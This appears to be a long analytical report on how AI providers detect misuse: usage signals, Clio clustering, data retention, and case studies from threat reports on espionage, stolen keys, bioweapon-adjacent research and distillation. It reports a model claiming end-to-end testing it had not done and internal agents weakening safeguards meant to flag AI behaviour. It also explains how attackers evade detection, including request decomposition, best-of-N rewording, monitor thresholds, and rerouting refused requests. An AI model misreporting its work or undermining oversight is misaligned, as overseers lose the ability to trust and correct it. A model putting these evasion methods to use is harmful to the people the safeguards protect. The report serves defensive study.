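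Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Ball thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Anthropic has a partial answer, because it expects other developers' safeguards to be weaker, but it is judging its competitors and benefits commercially from judging them strictly.

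Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the policy for refusing AI help to people working on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The policy's stated scope does not include medical research. But a hospital group that trains a language model on medical records also needs a pretraining pipeline, and its engineers might make the same requests as engineers at a frontier developer.

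Safety research is even harder to distinguish from frontier development. To find out whether removing dangerous texts from the training data makes a model safer, someone has to pretrain a model without them. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so the most useful experiments could also look the most like frontier development. An exemption for safety research would help, but frontier developers do safety research too, and anyone can claim in a prompt to be doing it.

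Verified access is less useful for AI research than for cybersecurity, where legitimacy depends largely on authorisation. A frontier developer owns the model it is training, so its work is fully authorised. Academics and safety researchers might apply for an exemption, but the developers that Anthropic most wants to identify have a reason to stay anonymous, because they could lose access if they revealed their identity.

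### Signals beyond the text

A provider could also consider the circumstances of a request. The table compares four kinds of evidence that might distinguish the frontier developer from the student in the example.

| Signal | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute scale | Whether a run uses one processor or thousands | The customer's processors are usually outside the provider's view | Argument only |
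| Codebase | Settings for huge runs, or a company's private training tools | Students and companies share many open-source tools | Argument only |
| Long or parallel agent runs | How much work proceeds without a person | Many other users work this way | OpenAI measured them in ordinary use but did not present them as a detector |
| Organisation | Who is likely to benefit | A developer can use personal accounts or a contractor | Anthropic's estimate that affected traffic would be concentrated |

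A provider usually sees more of a codebase through an agent than through a chat, because an agent often reads many files before changing one. If the frontier developer's agent opened a configuration file for 20,000 processors, the provider would have much better evidence than the bug alone. The developer could also hide that file by giving the agent only a small extract of the codebase, but the agent would then be less useful.

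Long or parallel agent runs are probably weak evidence of autonomous AI research by themselves. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed how outside individuals, outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found that more than 10% of users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold. A rule that flagged either pattern would catch a large and growing number of people, many of them outside software.

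Rapid growth in use does not distinguish AI research from other work either. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Over the same period, use grew 32-fold in customer support, more than the 27-fold growth in engineering.

OpenAI's research staff also provide a rough test of whether spending can identify AI research, because nearly all of them presumably work on frontier AI. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. Only the top tenth used more than $7,000, so a threshold at that level would have missed about nine in ten. A $2,400 threshold would have caught fewer than half in August but about half in October, when the median had risen to that level. OpenAI counts managers and support staff as "researchers", so some of the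 people missed may not have been doing research themselves. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because it depends on how many other customers spend as much.

The organisation sending a request may be the best of the four signals. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to come from very few organisations, which would make sense if frontier development is concentrated in a few companies. But that estimate depends on the classifier's flags, so it cannot independently confirm that they were right.

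Combining signals could help if they made different mistakes. If 0.03% of traffic really were frontier development, a system would have to be about 3,300 times more likely to flag a request that is frontier development than one that isn't for half its flags to be right. Two independent signals that were each 60 times more likely to do so would be enough together, since 60 × 60 is 3,600. But these signals are correlated, because large organisations also tend to have large codebases and long agent runs. A cloud company that trains no frontier models could easily trigger all three.

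### Counting research inside a company

An AI company can measure its own research much more easily, since it knows who its researchers are and which projects they work on. It doesn't have to guess whether a training loop is for a student exercise. It still has to sort the tasks and decide whether the agents completed them.

Epoch AI suggested in June that companies could use its list of research tasks to classify their internal AI logs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) did this for the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation, assigning their tokens to the kinds of work on the list. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August all categories had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens.

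OpenAI then had an AI agent classify whether tasks had succeeded, and grouped them by how long a person would need. It also counted how often people had to step in, which is a closer measure of autonomy than run length. Over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. An outside observer who knew only that these runs were long and successful might have mistaken them for autonomous research.

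The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), groups its measures into inputs (such as agent use), the research process, and outputs (such as experiments and changed lines of code). The table lists some of its results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), alongside what OpenAI could learn about a customer.

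| Internal measure | Result | What OpenAI could learn about a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed without human help | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | The agent's actions, but often not whether the result worked |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without human help | 35% in October, up from 13% in March | The same |
| Median daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | $2,400 in October, up 62% from September | The account's use, but not whether the user is a researcher |
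| Effort on safety and alignment, in workweeks | Up 77% from January to September | Very little, since most of this effort may happen outside the model |

From August to mid-October, agents working without human help succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Some of the other 75%, which *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes as failures, may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

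These gaps also make the overall trend harder to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose a company had only monitoring and serving tasks, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% even though the agents had not improved.

Unclear outcomes are another source of error, because the September report left them out of its success rates. If agents clearly succeeded on 40 tasks, clearly failed on 40 and had uncertain outcomes on 20, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The agent's own account may not settle the uncertain cases. The examples of Mythos 5's shortcomings in Anthropic's card include one in which the model reported end-to-end testing that it had not done.

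Even a company's internal records can be incomplete. OpenAI's September figures covered most but not all use of coding agents, because its tools were changing quickly. In October, it reported that two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company that uses its logs to count autonomous research needs to prevent its agents from interfering with those logs.

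A company that knows how its processors are allocated can notice when work moves from one of its models to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. A provider that blocks an outside developer's requests would record a similar drop on its model, but it could not tell whether the developer had stopped the work or taken it to a competitor.

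OpenAI wants AI companies to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Comparing these indicators across companies would require common definitions of a researcher, a task and a human intervention. OpenAI used an updated method for its own comparison between March and October, so even its successive reports may not be directly comparable.

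## What privacy-preserving usage analysis can and cannot find

To learn what customers do with its model, an AI company has to analyse their conversations, which are private and too numerous for people to read. In 2024 Anthropic described a system in which a language model reads the conversations and most analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. This can reveal unexpected uses that no classifier was trained to flag. But it works best on common patterns, so it is less suited to finding dangerous use, which is rare.

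### From a conversation to a category

The system is called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with public chats, including one from a user who wants to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data).

Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code counts the turns, while a small language model identifies the language and summarises the user's request in at most two sentences. The model's instructions are to omit names, places and other proper nouns, and to assume neither good nor bad faith.

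An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm uses these lists to divide the conversations into k groups. It puts each conversation in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats. Every conversation ends up in some group, however badly it fits. For large samples, k can be many thousands.

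Next, a stronger model names and describes each group. It gets 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, so that it can choose a name that distinguishes the group from its neighbours. The fine-tuning question was in a group called "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation".

To protect privacy, Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model deletes any remaining group whose description contains private information.

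Finally, Claude builds a hierarchy by proposing broader categories, merging duplicates and assigning each group to the category that fits best. It put the group with the fine-tuning question under machine learning, and then under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Someone who looked only at the top level would not know that the data contained any work on language models.

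Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, so a provider can afford to analyse very large samples.

### What the 94% accuracy measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio from end to end on 19,476 generated conversations whose subjects they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a Claude model invent narrower topics within each. They then generated the conversations from these topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without being given the categories. The researchers then supplied the categories, and Clio assigned each group to one.

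This method placed 94% of the conversations in the category they came from, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

In the last step, the right answer was always among the options. When Clio generated its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". A company looking for a new kind of misuse can't list the right categories in advance.

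Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about subjects such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to discuss the subjects, which also made the test conversations worse. True accuracy on such material may therefore be higher, but the test doesn't show by how much.

The test categories were also common, averaging about 1,000 conversations each. Categories that large are much easier to find than one with ten conversations among a million.

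People also checked individual stages on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out part of a long conversation about several subjects, though the model tended to keep the more harmful requests. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

Errors of that size can make the count for a rare activity unreliable, even though they hardly affect the count for a common one. Suppose 100 conversations in a million concern exploit development, and Clio wrongly adds 1 in 10,000 of the others to the same group. The group would then contain about 200 conversations, half of them misclassified. Correcting the count would require that group's error rate, but the published tests give only averages over many groups.

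### How private the results are

Tamkin and colleagues counted information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a 15-person business. They had a model score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and treated scores of 1 and 2 as private. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries contained private information. No group description scored below 4.

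This is good evidence that the layers work together, but 5,000 conversations produce far fewer group descriptions, so the last result rests on a smaller sample than it might seem. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, the researchers made the private examples by inserting invented details into safe descriptions, and real identifying details may be subtler.

Clio also offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, is hard to apply to descriptions in ordinary language. A description can expose a community without identifying anyone in it, for example by associating speakers of one language with an illegal activity.

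### Usage shares as evidence

A provider can use Clio's groups to estimate how common each kind of use is. In a random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development made up more than 10%, and writing, research and education each made up 6–10%. These estimates are useful evidence of what people commonly do, but much weaker evidence of how often they use a dangerous capability.

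One reason is that the categories mostly describe subjects and everyday tasks. The share of usage labeled machine learning would combine the fine-tuning question, coursework, and work on a new flagship model, and the share labeled security would combine patching and exploit development.

The published results also leave out business customers, including everyone who uses the API. Developers usually run automated agents through the API, so the figures omit much of the traffic where a long hacking run or autonomous research project would appear.

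The sampling method also affects the results. For its general usage figures, Anthropic sampled whole conversations, so a one-line question counted as much as a long session. For its comparison of languages, it sampled individual answers and kept one per conversation, which gives longer conversations more weight. If 1% of conversations concern security and contain 20 answers each, while the rest contain four, the first method gives security a 1% share and the second about 5%. Both figures are correct, but someone who compared them over time could mistake a change of method for a rise in security conversations.

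OpenAI's later studies, described in the previous section, cover some of what Clio's published figures omit. The Codex analysis includes organisations, and the breakdown of agent use by research task comes much closer to measuring a capability, though it covers only OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic's forecast that its limits on frontier AI development would affect 0.03% of Fable 5 traffic is also closer to a capability share, but it includes the classifier's unknown errors.

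### Checking classifiers against groups

Clio is more useful for finding where a classifier goes wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that Anthropic's existing misuse classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

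The disagreements were more informative than the correlation. Groups with many flags but low ratings pointed to false positives. The classifiers had flagged people asking for help with job applications, possibly because the personal details in a CV made the request look like an attempt to track someone. They had also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and programming questions related to security or networking. Anthropic therefore had evidence that classifiers could wrongly flag programming questions about a year and a half before programmers complained about the same problem on Fable 5, which used different classifiers.

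Conversation groups with high ratings but few flags suggested that the classifiers had missed some conversations. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Claude could still refuse requests that the classifiers missed.

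All these misses involved material common enough to form its own group. A few dangerous requests inside an otherwise harmless group would hardly change its average rating. If 997 networking questions are rated 1 and three requests for a working attack are rated 5, the group's average is 1.01.

The model's ratings are also an imperfect standard. When people rated 200 conversations, their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. That is close enough to show which groups deserve further review, but some disagreements between the ratings and the classifier may be errors in the ratings.

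### Abuse that is visible only in bulk

Some abuse is easier to recognise across a group of conversations than in any one of them. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Clio also flagged several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

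Several of these operations used formats that would have evaded a search for matching text. Clio grouped them anyway because it compares the meaning of summaries.

This strength doesn't carry over to decomposition, because the pieces of a harmful task usually differ from one another. Clio would probably put requests for a phishing kit's login form, email code and password-reset message in three different groups, each full of requests from ordinary web developers. The TwinGate monitor described earlier needed special training to group such requests together.

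### How a small campaign disappears

Minimum group sizes protect individuals, but they can hide a small number of attackers. Anthropic does not disclose its values of k because attackers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice, so the thresholds in the following example are invented.

A provider handles 20 million conversations a month and runs Clio on a random sample of one million. It keeps a group only if it contains at least 100 conversations from at least 50 accounts. That month, six accounts hold 240 conversations about breaking into the control systems of water-treatment plants. The sample contains about 12 of them.

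If the 12 conversations form a group of their own, Clio discards it for having too few conversations and too few accounts. Analysing all 20 million conversations would bring the group to 240, which is enough, but Clio would still discard it because they come from only six accounts.

The 12 conversations could also end up in a larger group, such as 500 conversations about industrial automation. That group passes both thresholds. The model that names it reads 50 of the 500 summaries, and there is about a 28% chance that none of the 12 is among them. If one or two are, the name probably won't reflect them, because the model is instructed to choose one that fits most of the summaries. The published statistics would then count the campaign as ordinary engineering.

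The provider could lower the account threshold to five, but it would then also keep a group of five employees at a small firm who had all asked about the firm's planned bankruptcy. The number of accounts can't be used to distinguish the employees from the attackers. The provider could instead exempt groups that a model classifies as dangerous from the threshold, but any harmless group that the model misclassified would lose the threshold's protection.

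A campaign spread over 60 accounts might pass the original threshold, so this kind of analysis is better at finding large operations than small, careful ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

### Research use and safety use

Anthropic deals with part of this problem by running Clio differently for safety work. It removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. It also includes some API traffic, which the published research excludes. Because these results can identify people, privacy depends on who has access to them.

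In the example, the six accounts would no longer be too few to keep. Their conversations could still go unnoticed in the group about industrial automation, so it also helps to narrow the data first. If a model searched the month's traffic for conversations about industrial control systems and found 3,000, the campaign's 240 would make up 8% of them, compared with about 0.001% of all traffic.

Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic selected conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting. Clio grouped these conversations, and staff reviewed the groups. Most of what they acted on was campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid, rather than an unfamiliar kind of interference.

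Narrowing the analysis by subject requires some idea of which subjects are dangerous, and it makes Clio less able to find unexpected harms. When Anthropic let Claude operate a computer desktop in October 2024, it instead selected conversations that used the new feature, so Clio could still find harms of any kind among them.

Anthropic does not automatically penalise accounts for falling into a suspicious group, because the group can include innocent users. Authorised staff review the conversations first, much as they do in the individual misuse investigations covered in the next section.

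### What a provider loses when it keeps nothing

Privacy-preserving usage analysis requires stored conversations. Under zero data retention, which many businesses negotiate, the provider deletes each request and answer after processing them. Real-time classifiers can still block a request, but Clio leaves out trusted organisations with such agreements, and nobody can re-examine their past traffic when a new kind of attack is discovered.

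Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them give the attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider with no records would treat the 300th attempt like the first. A provider could catch this attack by keeping only a count of flags for each account, but the count would miss requests that never trigger a flag.

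A thief using a company's credentials can send requests that each look ordinary, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. The theft becomes visible only when someone compares those requests with how the company normally uses the model.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had completed an internal report by early April 2026 on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards. On June 9, when it released Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

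The rule mainly affected organisations that had zero retention. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the standard limit for API data. Automated systems analyse the retained data, and by default no employee can read it. A small set of approved reviewers may read it in controlled circumstances, such as when a system flags a conversation, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. It can keep chats flagged as violations for up to two years, and classifier scores for up to seven.

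A 30-day retention window can still miss a patient attacker. If someone splits a task into four harmless-looking requests and sends one every 31 days, no two are ever in storage together. The task then takes three months, which may be acceptable for a weapons project, but spacing requests this way is impractical for an intrusion that needs thousands of them.

### Monitoring data the provider does not hold

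Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this rule, because regulations or contracts limit who may see their data. Anthropic's alternative for them is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage. *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that a public beta opened to eligible customers on November 23.

Customers can encrypt the stored conversations with their own keys. The automated systems search across requests for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for stolen credentials, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as by exploiting a flaw to access an internal database.

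When the systems find something, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can feed into its existing alert software. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. The team therefore has to look up the conversations in its own storage. It then reports back to Anthropic.

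| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who can read them | What reaches Anthropic's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, research use | Anthropic | Models; a few authorised staff | Descriptions of large groups |
| Clio, safety use | Anthropic | Models; a few authorised staff | For authorised staff, groups of any size, traceable to accounts |
| 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | Automated systems; approved reviewers in controlled cases | Flagged conversations, where Anthropic holds the data |
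| EFS | The customer's cloud storage | Automated systems; the customer's staff | The customer's report on its review |

Giving the flags to the customer makes sense when an outsider has stolen its key, an employee is misusing the model or an agent has gone wrong, because the customer wants to stop all of these. But if the organisation's leaders are responsible for the misuse, they receive the Safety Case. Anthropic limits that risk by choosing which organisations are eligible, and it still applies its real-time classifiers to them.

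Separate storage may also divide the evidence. On Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. An attacker who sends half of a task through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own service leaves half of the record with each company. Someone using keys stolen from several businesses would likewise leave part of the record with each. Unless the automated systems can compare these records, the attacker's requests fall into separate linkable groups, and the limits that the proof described earlier puts on any monitor apply.

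Some customers currently have neither retention nor EFS. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for EFS have zero retention until December 31, 2026. Until then, those that have not joined the beta can use Fable with safeguards that assess only one request at a time. After that date, AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says it looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the conversations. OpenAI would therefore learn of a problem directly, whereas Anthropic relies on its customers to review a case and report back.

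Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor the coverage by Pogorelec and Abdullahi gives any error rates. Even a modest false-alarm rate could matter to a customer. If a bank has 10,000 users and the system wrongly opens a case on 0.1% of them each month, the security team has ten false cases to review, which is manageable. At 1%, the team has 100 and may start to ignore cases.

If customers reviewed every Safety Case and reported the result, Anthropic could estimate precision fairly well. The reports would be much less useful for estimating recall, because a security team has no reason to review traffic that produced no Safety Case. Customers could measure recall by having their own testers imitate a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, without warning the security team, and counting how many of the tests led to a case.

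## What AI companies' threat reports reveal

AI companies sometimes publish threat reports describing serious misuse that their investigators have confirmed. These reports are the best public evidence of how real attackers, rather than hired testers, use AI models. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation.

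The report resembles what doctors call a case series, a detailed description of some patients without a comparison group. A case series can establish that something happens and suggest how to recognise it, but it can't show how common it is or how many cases went unnoticed.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals, partly because anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the group's setup. Investigators can therefore no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication.

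### A Russian espionage campaign

Anthropic links one group to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Some of its traffic resembled ordinary office and engineering work, such as researching organisations, registering web domains and sorting large amounts of email. Other traffic was plainly offensive. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, and automated agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' written instructions.

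The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

Anthropic does not say what led it to the group, how long the campaign had run or how much of the traffic its classifiers had flagged. Without the last figure, outsiders can't tell whether the classifiers missed the malware work or flagged it early and Anthropic was slow to act. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 would prohibit that work, but the group used older models with weaker safeguards.

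Microsoft published its own findings in July on one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. Microsoft had therefore seen part of the campaign from the victims' side, but Anthropic does not say whether Microsoft's work helped it find the accounts.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

Several of the extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to release it. During some break-ins, the attackers took the victims' keys for AI services. They used one of these keys for about three weeks, and in that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued an attack on a nonprofit and developed an online shop for stolen card data.

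Three weeks is a long time for these attackers, who in another break-in went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Closing the account after three weeks can prevent later attacks, but it doesn't help the organisations already robbed.

A stolen key hides an attacker because the traffic appears to come from the key's owner. Sun and colleagues tested a rule of trusting established accounts and blocking new ones. A stolen key defeats that rule because the thief inherits the owner's history.

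Attack traffic on a stolen key can still stand out from the owner's normal use. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations in spring 2026 reduced this risk by rotating among stolen keys, which mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own. The hacktivist used only stolen keys throughout the month-long campaign and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Google has found related methods. SecurityBrief describes a case in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud account and switched on the AI services there. To the provider, this could look like a customer trying a new product. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case, in which a criminal used a victim's cloud systems to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials. All of this took under six hours, so a review the next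 morning would have been too late to stop it.

### A research platform that concealed its users

The best-documented discovery began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although similar work can also support vaccines. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

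Investigators found a platform that let dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude use AI models. It routed their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and false accounts outside that service.

Those developers knew the classifier was blocking some of their customers, so they had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model whenever Claude refused them. If Anthropic had looked no further than the original block, it would have recorded a success even though the researchers got their answers from the other model.

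Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added an automated test that failed if a sensitive prompt reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Many legitimate developers want the same fix, and labeling the work "software engineering" would have been correct. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit papers that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

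The classifiers played a smaller part in the other four biology cases. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic judged that the researcher gained little. Another user took about an hour with Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins with possible medical uses, and the classifiers mostly let this work through by design.

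Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. As Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains, sensitive research combined with attempts to hide it was enough for a ban. Some of the concealment is suspicious in itself. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. But hiding one's location is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because anyone in an unsupported country has to do it to use Claude.

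Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical biology "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that providers also need to know who the user is.

### Distillation and the pattern of accounts

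Distillation is the clearest case in which labelling individual requests is the wrong approach. Since February 2026, Anthropic has attributed unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. These developers mostly used Claude for coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and long agent tasks, as its ordinary customers do.

Some of the requests came from ordinary people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same. A customer's coding question was genuine, and only its route and later use made it part of a distillation campaign.

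The dangerous capability may not appear in the traffic. In Anthropic's experiments, distilling a frontier model could help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects. A classifier that labelled every exchange correctly might therefore flag almost none of them.

The number of requests per account is not a reliable signal by itself. The last column of the table shows Anthropic's totals per account per day.

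| Developer | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A single coding agent can make hundreds of requests in one run, so even Alibaba's accounts might have looked like those of busy programmers. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, which would be unremarkable for any user. The campaigns become obvious only when a provider links the accounts. Anthropic links them using metadata and signs of irregular activity, and tries to trace a whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

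Repeated wording can also help. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a similar campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google's systems recognised it in real time.

The distillers adapt to such defences. One developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the developer then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that treated the pool as one customer would have attributed three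 companies' activity to one.

No change to a provider's monitoring would let it detect transcript sales that happen outside its systems. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those conversations had reached Anthropic as traffic from many unrelated users.

Investigating these networks also intrudes on people's privacy. The forwarded traffic included names, company documents and working passwords from people who had never chosen to use Claude. In at least one alarming request, a user whom Anthropic considers likely to have ties to the Chinese military was analysing surveillance footage of one person. The request came through a distillation network, but the user had nothing to do with distillation.

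### Which signals worked

Anthropic gives the most detail about how it found the nine influence operations. Outside tips led to two, one from researchers who track the Russian Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes two more to "internal detections" and the other five to its own investigations, without saying what prompted those investigations. It says even less about how it discovered the main hacking cases, though that information would be the most useful evidence about cyber classifiers.

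OpenAI's published cases rely heavily on information from outside the conversations. In one Chinese-language case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) found that someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects accounts developing malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram. In a Korean-language case, OpenAI's findings overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix.

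These links identify users far better than a prompt can, but they depend on attackers making mistakes or on someone else having already noticed an attack. Google said in February that it had disrupted campaigns "based on their operational security failures", although the activity had also triggered Gemini's safety responses.

The volume and repetition of prompts sometimes help identify hacking. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits. But Google also found that attackers, like other users, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. Anthropic's report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators that ran vulnerability research around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A legitimate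 security laboratory could produce similar traffic, but this group also attacked organisations without permission.

Judging single requests by their content failed most clearly when users split or disguised their work, as expected from the decomposition benchmarks. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware used free accounts under 16 organisations. Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious direct requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into small web-development tasks. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a similar method from 2025, in which malware developers opened one-off ChatGPT sessions with temporary email addresses and made a small improvement in each.

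Several other cases in Anthropic's report show how ordinary the requests could look.

| Case | What the requests looked like | What revealed it | Duration | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile developers in Yemen | Flight-control software, split across sessions | Internal investigation | Not stated | Test of a guided rocket, which appears to have failed |
| Surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Software engineering | Not stated | Not stated | Platform targeting about 25 million SIM cards; banning the account did not disable it |
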